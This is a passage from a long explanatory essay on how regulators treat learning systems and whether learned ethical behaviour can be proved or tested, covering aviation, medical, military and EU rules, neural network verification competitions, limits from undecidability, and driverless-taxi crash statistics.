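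TR 5469 is a technical report, so it neither permits nor forbids anything, including learning while a system is in service. A more formal series, TS 22440, is to replace it. The part of that series with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Both TR 5469 and TS 22440 concern functional safety rather than ethical behaviour.

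### Medicine agrees on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows learned components in medical devices. It judges the device by its intended use, and the maker has to show either reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective or, more commonly, that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The maker does not have to trace a neural network's weights to requirements.

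It was harder to decide how to regulate devices that change after approval. A significant change normally requires a new application. Since a 2022 change in the law, a maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the care robot's refusal detector counted as a medical device, the maker might propose to retrain it on recordings from new hospitals and release the new version only if it missed no more refusals than before on a fixed set of test recordings. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, such an update would need no new application.

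The plan must also specify whether the changes happen automatically and whether devices at different sites may come to differ. So the FDA can in principle authorise learning in service within limits it has agreed to beforehand, whereas EASA's proposal would not allow it. One reason for the difference may be that many medical AI devices advise a doctor, who has time to disagree.

Reviewers consider whether a device works equally well for different groups of patients, which is a matter of fairness, but they don't assess whether it makes morally good choices. Few devices have moral choices to make.

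### Weapons

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It doesn't bar learned components or set a failure rate. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must go through rigorous verification and realistic testing. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before deployment. The exceptions include some defensive systems that people supervise, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

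A weapon whose operation changes, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again to confirm that it has kept its safety features. A weapon that learned continuously in the field could hardly meet this requirement.

The directive addresses ethics more directly than the civilian safety standards do. It requires that these weapons be used in compliance with the law of war and that their AI be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI. But most of these duties fall on the people who design, authorise and use the weapons, and the directive gives no test for whether a program has learned, say, to recognise a surrendering soldier.

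### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, permits high-risk AI systems if their makers meet duties that include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An amending law has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For aircraft, the Act works through EASA's rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these duties. The Act does not cover military systems.

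The Act allows systems to keep learning after they enter service. Their makers must reduce the risk that biased outputs return as training data, but they don't need a new assessment for changes they specified in the original one, which is similar to the FDA's arrangement. The Act sets no numerical failure rate and doesn't require anyone to prove a property of a network. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, and what that means in practice will depend largely on technical standards.

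### Do any of these rules cover ethical behaviour?

Most of these documents mention ethics, but usually as a duty of the people who make or use the machine. EASA's framework includes an ethics-based assessment whose topics, according to Waller, include personal privacy, unfair bias, effects on society and the environment, and the risk that staff lose their skills. An autopilot could satisfy every item without being able to make a moral decision. The AI Act comes closer to addressing the machine's own decisions, because it requires makers to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and what a machine does can affect those rights. Neither document describes how to show that a machine choosing between two actions picks the morally better one.

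BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's standard on robot ethics, doesn't fill this gap. Charisi and colleagues point out that it sets out the issues on which people should consider ethical decisions but doesn't prescribe requirements.

Safety standards enforce part of morality, since they cover injuries and deaths, but they could lead to a worse design for the care robot. A hazard analysis would list failing to report an insulin refusal as a danger. It would be unlikely to list reporting a clear-headed woman who chose to skip a vitamin tablet, because nobody gets hurt. The easiest robot to approve would therefore report every refusal, regardless of the patient's wishes.

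The hospital could prevent this by requiring the robot not to report a competent patient's harmless refusals. Programmers who wrote the rule by hand could trace that requirement to code and tests like any other. If the robot learned from the nurses instead, the developers would have to show by other means that it meets the requirement, and none of these standards or laws specifies what evidence would be enough.

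## Can learned moral behaviour be formally verified?

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence that a learned component meets a requirement. To get one, engineers need a method that works on a network of that size, and a requirement written in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. The methods have improved a great deal since 2017, but nobody knows how to write most moral requirements in those terms.

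### A set of inputs and a property of the outputs

A trained network is a fixed formula that turns some numbers into others. To verify it, an engineer chooses a set of inputs, such as every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a certain amount per pixel. The engineer also states a property the outputs must have, such as that "stop sign" gets the highest score. A program called a verifier then searches the set for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. If the verifier shows that there is none, it has proved the property for every input in the set. It may also run out of time before it does either.

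An annual competition for verifiers uses this format. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers can quickly check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no quick check for a claimed proof, so a false one may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

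### Two units and four cases

A network with two inputs is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the network compute:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 3.

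The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 2 together. In fact, h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" because they overestimate so badly, although they work well in practice.

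A verifier can get the exact answer by considering separately whether each unit is passing its number on or outputting zero:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the formula is linear, so standard methods find its maximum easily. The true maximum is 2, so the requirement holds. If the requirement were that y never exceeds 1.5, the same search would find a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 2.

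Two units make four cases, and every further unit can double the number. The care robot's network in the previous section had fifty units. If its ten inputs were measurements such as blood sugar instead of yes-or-no facts, the hospital could no longer test it on every possible input. Its fifty units would allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, and a computer checking a million cases a second would need about 36 years to check them all. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

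In practice, verifiers avoid most of the cases, for example by using better bounds. When z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. If we replace each unit with that line, x₂ cancels out and y is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This proves the requirement without any splitting, though a stricter limit of 2.5 would still require splitting. The best tools of 2026 combine such bounds with splitting. They split one unit, recompute the bounds for each half, and drop any half in which the bounds already prove the property.

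### Aircraft collision avoidance in 2017 and 2026

Guy Katz and colleagues made verifying useful networks look feasible with the method they described in *Reluplex* (2017). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains the idea. Apart from its ReLUs, a network consists of linear equations, which ordinary solvers handle well. Earlier solvers split each ReLU into two cases and soon had too many combinations to search. Reluplex treats the ReLU as a basic operation and splits it into cases only when necessary.

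Katz and colleagues tried their verification method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice. The networks were roughly ten times the size that earlier methods could handle.

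The researchers wrote ten properties. One required a network to advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, and Reluplex proved it. Another required that, when the aircraft were far apart in height and the last advice had been a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found an encounter in which the network did neither. Some runs took seconds and others days, and a few never finished.

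These networks, like the ones Christensen and colleagues checked, were used in place of a much larger table of advice. A proof also covers encounters that fall between the table's entries, which a comparison with the table would miss.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. The 2026 competition included 186 verification problems on them, with a limit of just under two minutes each, and three tools solved them all. The property was proved in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47.

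### How large a network can engineers verify?

The competition has grown along with the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main sets, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

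The largest network in the main sets was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The competition's winner proved all 18 properties posed about it. Each required VGG-16 to keep the same classification of a picture when slight changes were made to anywhere from one pixel to the whole image.

However, the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition also included two vision transformers, which have the same kind of architecture as language models but only about 70,000 weights each. The task was to prove that their classifications stayed the same as long as no pixel value changed by more than 1/255 of its range. The winner answered 123 of the 200 questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could have scored just as well.

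Verifiers can be faulty. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which came second and was written mostly with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Many verifiers also model the network with exact numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds them, and near a boundary this small difference can change the answer.

The results for road signs are less encouraging. The competition set 45 properties to check on three networks that recognise traffic signs, all again concerning small changes to the picture. No tool proved any of the properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they give up some accuracy. One network trained this way correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs, but the winning tool could prove for only 66% of the set that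 it would stay correct when each pixel value changed by up to 2/255.

### What has anyone proved about language models?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) say that existing verification methods do not readily apply to these models, partly because the inputs and outputs are so large and the output is random.

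Researchers have tested small models with the usual check of whether small changes to the input alter the answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this check to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the method tries to certify that the most likely next token would stay the same if those numbers shifted by up to 0.002. It succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs because they rely on a safety margin that the researchers chose by experiment. With a smaller margin, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some of the certificates were wrong.

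Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) ask how likely a model is to give an acceptable response to a given prompt, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know. Their program, BEAVER, explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a separate checker labels each finished response as acceptable or not. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90, the unacceptable ones 0.04 and the unfinished ones 0.06, the chance of an acceptable response must lie between 0.90 and 0.96. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from a sample of responses.

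Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and checked for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below a chosen threshold. With the same budget, BEAVER could certify that a prompt was risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method could. Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree but calculate only a minimum for the chance of a harmful response, so their method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

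These results are rigorous and cover very large models, but each concerns a single prompt, and its limits no longer apply if a user adds a comma. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results to many prompts by sampling, which again gives statistical confidence instead of certainty. They found with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled from were risky.

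The limits also depend on the checker, which may be a list of forbidden words, another trained network or, for Nazeri and colleagues, a human moderator. If the checker misses politely phrased threats, the model can have a provably low chance of producing "harmful" text and still threaten people. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees hold only relative to the checker.

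### Requirements that nobody can write down

Robustness to small changes is popular with verifiers partly because it is easy to specify. For a photograph x and a limit ε, every picture x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x must get the same label as x. A person can label x as a stop sign without having to define what a stop sign is.

Now suppose the care robot has a camera, and the hospital wants a proof that it calls a nurse whenever the picture shows a patient hiding her tablet. The set of inputs would be all such pictures. No list of pixel ranges describes them, because the patient may be near or far, in daylight or lamplight, and may use either hand. Developers trained a network for this job because they couldn't write such a description. "Does not harm a person" is even harder to describe, since it also depends on what happens after the robot acts.

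This obstacle is separate from the moral disagreements discussed earlier. Even if all nurses agreed on when to report a hidden tablet, nobody could specify which arrays of pixels show one.

Robustness is a poor substitute for the missing requirement. If the network misreads the original photograph, a robustness proof guarantees that it will misread all the similar ones too. With text, robustness can even be undesirable. "She has taken her insulin" and "She hasn't taken her insulin" differ by a few characters, and a robot that treated them alike would be dangerous.

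One set of problems in the competition is an attempt to deal with meaning. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one about medical questions to chatbots and one in which people ask whether they are talking to a machine. They generated variations of each sentence with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A small classifier had to give every point in the box the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be something nobody could type. The box may also leave out a rewording that the designers didn't think of, which the proof then doesn't cover.

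### Would better tools help?

A verifier a million times faster would be able to check many more properties of the kinds people can already specify. It might prove that a large vision network still recognises a pedestrian when the picture gets slightly darker. Someone would still have to work out how to define "hiding her tablet" in terms of pixels.

Engineers can get around the problem when the inputs already have a meaning. The ACAS Xu researchers could write "near and approaching from the left" as ranges of numbers because the networks receive distances and angles. Similarly, if a care robot's network receives facts about the patient, the hospital could require that a refusal of insulin always lead to a call, that changing only the patient's religion never change the answer, and that a higher estimate of harm never turn "report" into "do not report". The last two requirements compare two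 runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's old language for writing properties couldn't express such comparisons, but a new version released in 2026 can.

These are moral requirements, and a verifier could prove that a network meets them even if it learned its behaviour from nurses. The claim that nobody can verify learned ethics is therefore too broad. This leaves open how much such a proof is worth when the facts come from learned perception.

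Dennis and Fisher say that a requirement that a robot always do the right thing is difficult, perhaps impossible, to formalise, because people disagree about many dilemmas and have no general definition of the right answer. They suggest proving narrower properties instead. An engineer can show that a program correctly follows its ethical theory, or that it does the right thing in a particular kind of situation, for example that a smart home tries to get people out whenever there is a fire. Even together, such properties don't add up to the general requirement. A hospital could prove fifty of them and learn nothing about how its system would behave in a situation that none of them covers.

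When the inputs are pixels, engineers sometimes use a second network to supply the missing description. In another of the competition's problem sets, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network. This makes the requirement easy to write, because the estimate must simply be close to the distance given to the first network. The proof covers every picture that the first network can draw within the chosen ranges, but only tests can show whether real roads look like those pictures.

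The checkers for language models work in much the same way. In each case a trained network takes the place of a definition, and the proof is only as reliable as that network. This can be an improvement if the network is easier to test than the system it helps to check. But it would be an odd way to verify ethics, because a network trained on people's judgements to recognise harm has itself learned bottom-up.

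### A theorem about arbitrary agents

Some writers have argued that certainty about a machine's behaviour is impossible in principle. Jilk (2016) gave a proof in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. He describes an agent as a program that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an input, and its history as the full record of both. A set of rules divides all possible histories into good and bad ones. Jilk assumes that the rules are non-trivial (they allow some histories and forbid others) and viable (an agent with a good history can always keep it good). He concludes that no procedure can correctly determine, for every agent and every such set of rules, whether the agent will follow the rules.

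Jilk relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. A more direct argument shows why. Suppose the care robot must never give a double dose and may always do nothing. Take any computer program Q and build a robot that works like this:

- In each cycle, run one more step of Q.
- If Q has not finished, do nothing.
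- If Q has finished, give a double dose.

This robot obeys the rule only if Q runs forever. A procedure that could check every robot could therefore determine, for every program Q, whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The robot contains no learned part. A programmer could write its code by hand in a few lines that anyone could read. Q might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Whether the robot is safe would then depend on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists and which mathematicians have tried to settle since 1742. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer written ethics to learned ethics, because it applies to both.

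Jilk's proof needs a small repair. His definition of viability guarantees a good action for each possible next input, but the agent has to act before it knows which input will come. The proof therefore needs a single action that is good for every possible next input, and a program that can find it. Both exist if the rules always allow doing nothing, as in the example, so the conclusion holds at least for such rules.

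### Why restricted designs escape

The theorem rules out a verification procedure that works for every agent, but as Jilk himself points out, properties of a particular agent may still be provable. For example, an agent that never acts is easy to verify against most prohibitions.

Designers can also keep to kinds of program for which a general procedure does exist. The pedestrian crossing had only twelve combinations of lights and requests, so a model checker was bound to finish. A trained ReLU network of fixed size is also restricted enough. It does a set number of additions, multiplications and comparisons and then stops, so there are finitely many cases and a verifier could in principle work through them all. The obstacle there is time. In this respect a network that has stopped learning is easier to verify than an arbitrary hand-written program, which may loop for ever. (Strictly speaking,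 every real computer has a finite memory and so a finite number of states. But a single kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different patterns, so this is little comfort.)

The advantage disappears if the network becomes part of a less restricted system. A robot that uses a network to write programs and then runs them can behave like any program, including the one with the double dose.

Another option is to accept a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Interval bounds work this way. They never approve a network that breaks the requirement, but they failed to approve the small network above, even though it satisfied the requirement. A hospital could decide to use only programs that such a checker approves. It would have to reject some safe programs, and programmers would have to write in a style that the checker can handle.

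Jilk also considers adding a run-time monitor, which he calls a "governor". Engineers would verify it once and wouldn't have to verify it again when the rest of the agent changed. The governor needs rules that a program can apply, and some sensible rules don't qualify. For example, if the agent may install new software only when that software will always obey the rules, the governor has to solve the problem that the theorem shows to be unsolvable. The designers could require every new version to use the same governor, but this would limit what the new versions could be.

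Jilk doubts that rules about actions can guarantee good outcomes, even with a working governor. His example is "never kill a human". If the rule lists weapons and poisons, the list will never be complete, and an agent that gains by killing may find a method that isn't on it. If the rule instead forbids causing a death, someone has to define "cause". He accepts that a limited approach can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. A robot that hands out medicine fits that description better than a general-purpose robot does.

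Learning does strengthen one part of Jilk's case. Anyone who verifies an agent directly has to repeat the proof whenever its program changes. If the agent learns during use, a single proof would have to allow for everything it might experience. If a hospital freezes the network before verifying it, the proof has to cover only one set of weights.

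## Can testing and a record of safe operation replace proof?

Testing needs no formal description of the inputs, because someone only has to judge each result. A hospital that can't define a hidden tablet in pixels can still film a few hundred hidden tablets and count how many the robot misses. How much testing can establish depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### The zero-failure bound

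Suppose a component fails with probability p on each use, and that the uses are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, statisticians find the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the care robot correctly reports 300 dangerous refusals in a row, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 1%. A robot with a higher failure probability would miss at least one refusal in at least 95% of such runs of 300. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

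In continuous operation, a system with a failure rate of λ per hour survives T hours with probability e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand aircraft, each carrying passengers for ten hours a day, would take about 82 years.

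Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. The versions would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of one very reliable program. The same objection applies to networks trained on the same data.

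Kalra and Paddock applied the bound to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the required mileage has changed little.

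### Prior evidence, larger fleets and simulation

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give only about even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. One reply, which the paper also examines, is that engineers never start from complete ignorance.

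An engineer who is already confident in a system needs much less testing to reach a strong conclusion. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the system fails once in a billion hours, and gives a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000 hours. If the system then runs for 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years, without failing, the probability of the worse rate drops to about half a per cent, and the engineer becomes more than 99% sure of the better one. But a system that failed once in a million hours would have passed the same test 97% of the time. The engineer had ruled out that possibility before the test began, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief. For conventional software, engineers can support such a belief with traced requirements and simple code. A learned component lacks that support, although proofs of narrower properties could provide some of it.

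A larger fleet accumulates operating hours faster, but copies of one program add independent evidence only when they run in different situations. If a thousand robots share a fault that appears when the clocks go back, a year of service by the whole fleet provides only one independent test for that fault.

Simulation can greatly speed up testing. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million hours of use, and a simulator stages it in every run. Three thousand successful runs limit the chance of failure in that situation to one in a thousand, so the situation causes a failure at most once in a billion hours. This conclusion depends on the realism of the simulator and the accuracy of the estimate of how often the situation arises, and it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to stage.

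Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driverless system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Results like these are enough to keep a system off the road, but good results would be less conclusive, because the simulator might leave out the dangerous situations.

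### The record of driverless taxis

The best statistical case for a system with learned parts comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It compares Waymo's rates for eleven types of crash with those of human drivers, based on police records and an estimate of unreported crashes. The biggest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where those causing an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

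Researchers outside the company have since reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government. These reports include scrapes too minor for drivers to normally report to the police, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported. That left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They compared these with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving in and around the same four cities, excluding motorways.

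| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car ran into the back | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
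| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hit a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is very unlikely to be luck. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles to judge. Waymo drove proportionally more in San Francisco than human drivers did, but this barely affects the overall figure. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 is still 67% fewer.

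The figures for deaths are far less informative. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers had only about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, with a one-in-three chance of none. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 215 million with one. Waymo's driverless total passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Useful evidence about fatal crashes is therefore becoming available for this one company, after years of service on public roads.

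Caution is warranted because deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the company supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions, whose wording may influence readers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify similar descriptions from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven.

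About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Empty cars affect injury comparisons much more than crash comparisons.

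Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo published a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company claimed an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles. The company's figure is close to the IIHS result for injuries.

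Nobody can do the same calculation for most other operators. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but nobody can convert that count to a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

### What a crash record shows about ethics

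Hurting fewer people is a moral improvement, so a crash record is some evidence about a machine's ethics. It can also reveal unfairness, since a fleet might reduce crashes overall while putting cyclists at more risk. The three cyclist crashes in the IIHS sample are too few to rule this out, as they are consistent with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many, but more miles can settle the question. On its own safety page, Waymo claims 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

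Other moral failures don't appear in crash or injury counts. If a car doesn't cross a solid white line to let an ambulance through, a patient may die without any crash being recorded. An injury count would also miss the care robot's needless report about a skipped vitamin tablet.

Conflicts between values are also rare, so even a long record may contain few of them. Suppose the care robot completes 100,000 medicine rounds without a mistake, and one round in 10,000 involves a real conflict between a patient's safety and her wishes. The zero-failure bound limits its overall failure rate to 3 in 100,000. But the record contains only ten conflicts, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate in conflicts of up to 26% (using the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials). To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need 300 conflicts handled without a mistake, or three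 million rounds. It could stage conflicts instead, but it would then need to know how well tests of moral judgement predict what the robot does on the ward.

There is also no agreed verdict to score the robot against when experienced nurses disagree about a conflict. Shaw and colleagues accept this limit, saying that an action can be proved moral only relative to a particular ethical theory and that the major theories agree only in fairly narrow situations. A hospital could score only the cases where its nurses agree, but it would then learn nothing about how the robot handles the harder cases where they don't.

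Where there is an agreed verdict, learning theory gives a sufficient number of examples. Shaw and colleagues use this formula:

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of judged cases, |H| is the number of rules the learner could choose from, ε is the error rate we will tolerate, and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. The guarantee assumes that the right rule is among the candidates, that the learned rule fits every judged case, and that the cases come from the situations the machine will meet.

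When the hospital tests a robot that has finished learning, there is only one rule to test, so ln |H| is zero. With δ = 0.05 the formula becomes m ≥ 3/ε, which is the zero-failure bound again, and 300 fresh cases are enough for a 1% limit. Guaranteeing before training that the robot will learn successfully takes many more cases. A learner that could choose any rule based on ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities and would need about 71,000 cases. The hospital would do better to decide all 1,024 inputs one by one. If the designers allow only rules of the form "report if at least one of these conditions holds", where each condition requires a particular fact to be true or to be false, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules and about 1,400 cases are enough. But that helps only if the right rule has this form. Shaw and colleagues concede that finding a suitable family of rules and collecting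 the examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

### Retraining and new surroundings

A test result describes the version of the program that was tested. When developers retrain a network, its failures may change even if its average score doesn't, so the old record is weaker evidence about the new version.

Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of December 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, which is at least 15 million a month. Human drivers would have about 60 reportable crashes over 15 million miles, so a month is long enough to check whether a new version still crashes much less often than people do. But they would have only a third of a fatal crash on average over that distance. If Waymo released a new version every month, no version would build up a useful record of its own on deaths.

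A record that spans many versions is better evidence about the organisation than about any one program. Teoh and colleagues interpret their result partly in this way. Earlier studies had put the crash rate 64% and 55% below the human rate, so their finding of 68% below suggests that the company has maintained its level of safety while changing the technology. A regulator could reasonably trust such a company more, but would still be relying on it to catch bad updates before release.

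New surroundings raise a similar problem. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo has yet to enter. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in their sample were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Claims Journal (2026) reported in a headline that Waymo had suspended its service in Atlanta, which was not one of the four cities in the study, because its cars could not handle floods. Similarly, a care robot's safety record on a surgical ward, where most patients are alert, might not apply to a dementia ward.

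### Should machines only have to match people?

We have assumed so far that a critical system needs strong evidence that it will fail very rarely. Shaw and colleagues would require only that a machine behave at least as well as people do. They say it is infeasible to guarantee that a machine will never do wrong, because we would have to predict both the principles it learns and every circumstance in which it applies them. We have no such guarantee for people either, and they are the only autonomous moral agents we know.

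There are practical reasons to take this seriously. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could lead to many avoidable deaths if cars that were merely safer than human drivers were available sooner. According to the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes in 50 million miles, plus seven crashes of unknown severity, while human drivers would have had about 68 injury crashes over the same distance in the same cities. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, complained in its article *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless but accepts the deaths that human drivers cause.

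As safeguards, Shaw and colleagues ask that a machine be able to adopt a new community's morals, that its principles be consistent and apply to everyone, and that it have as few firm principles as possible. They propose extracting logical statements from the network and flagging any that conflict. This would catch some errors, but it would miss a robot that never reports anybody, because that behavior is consistent.

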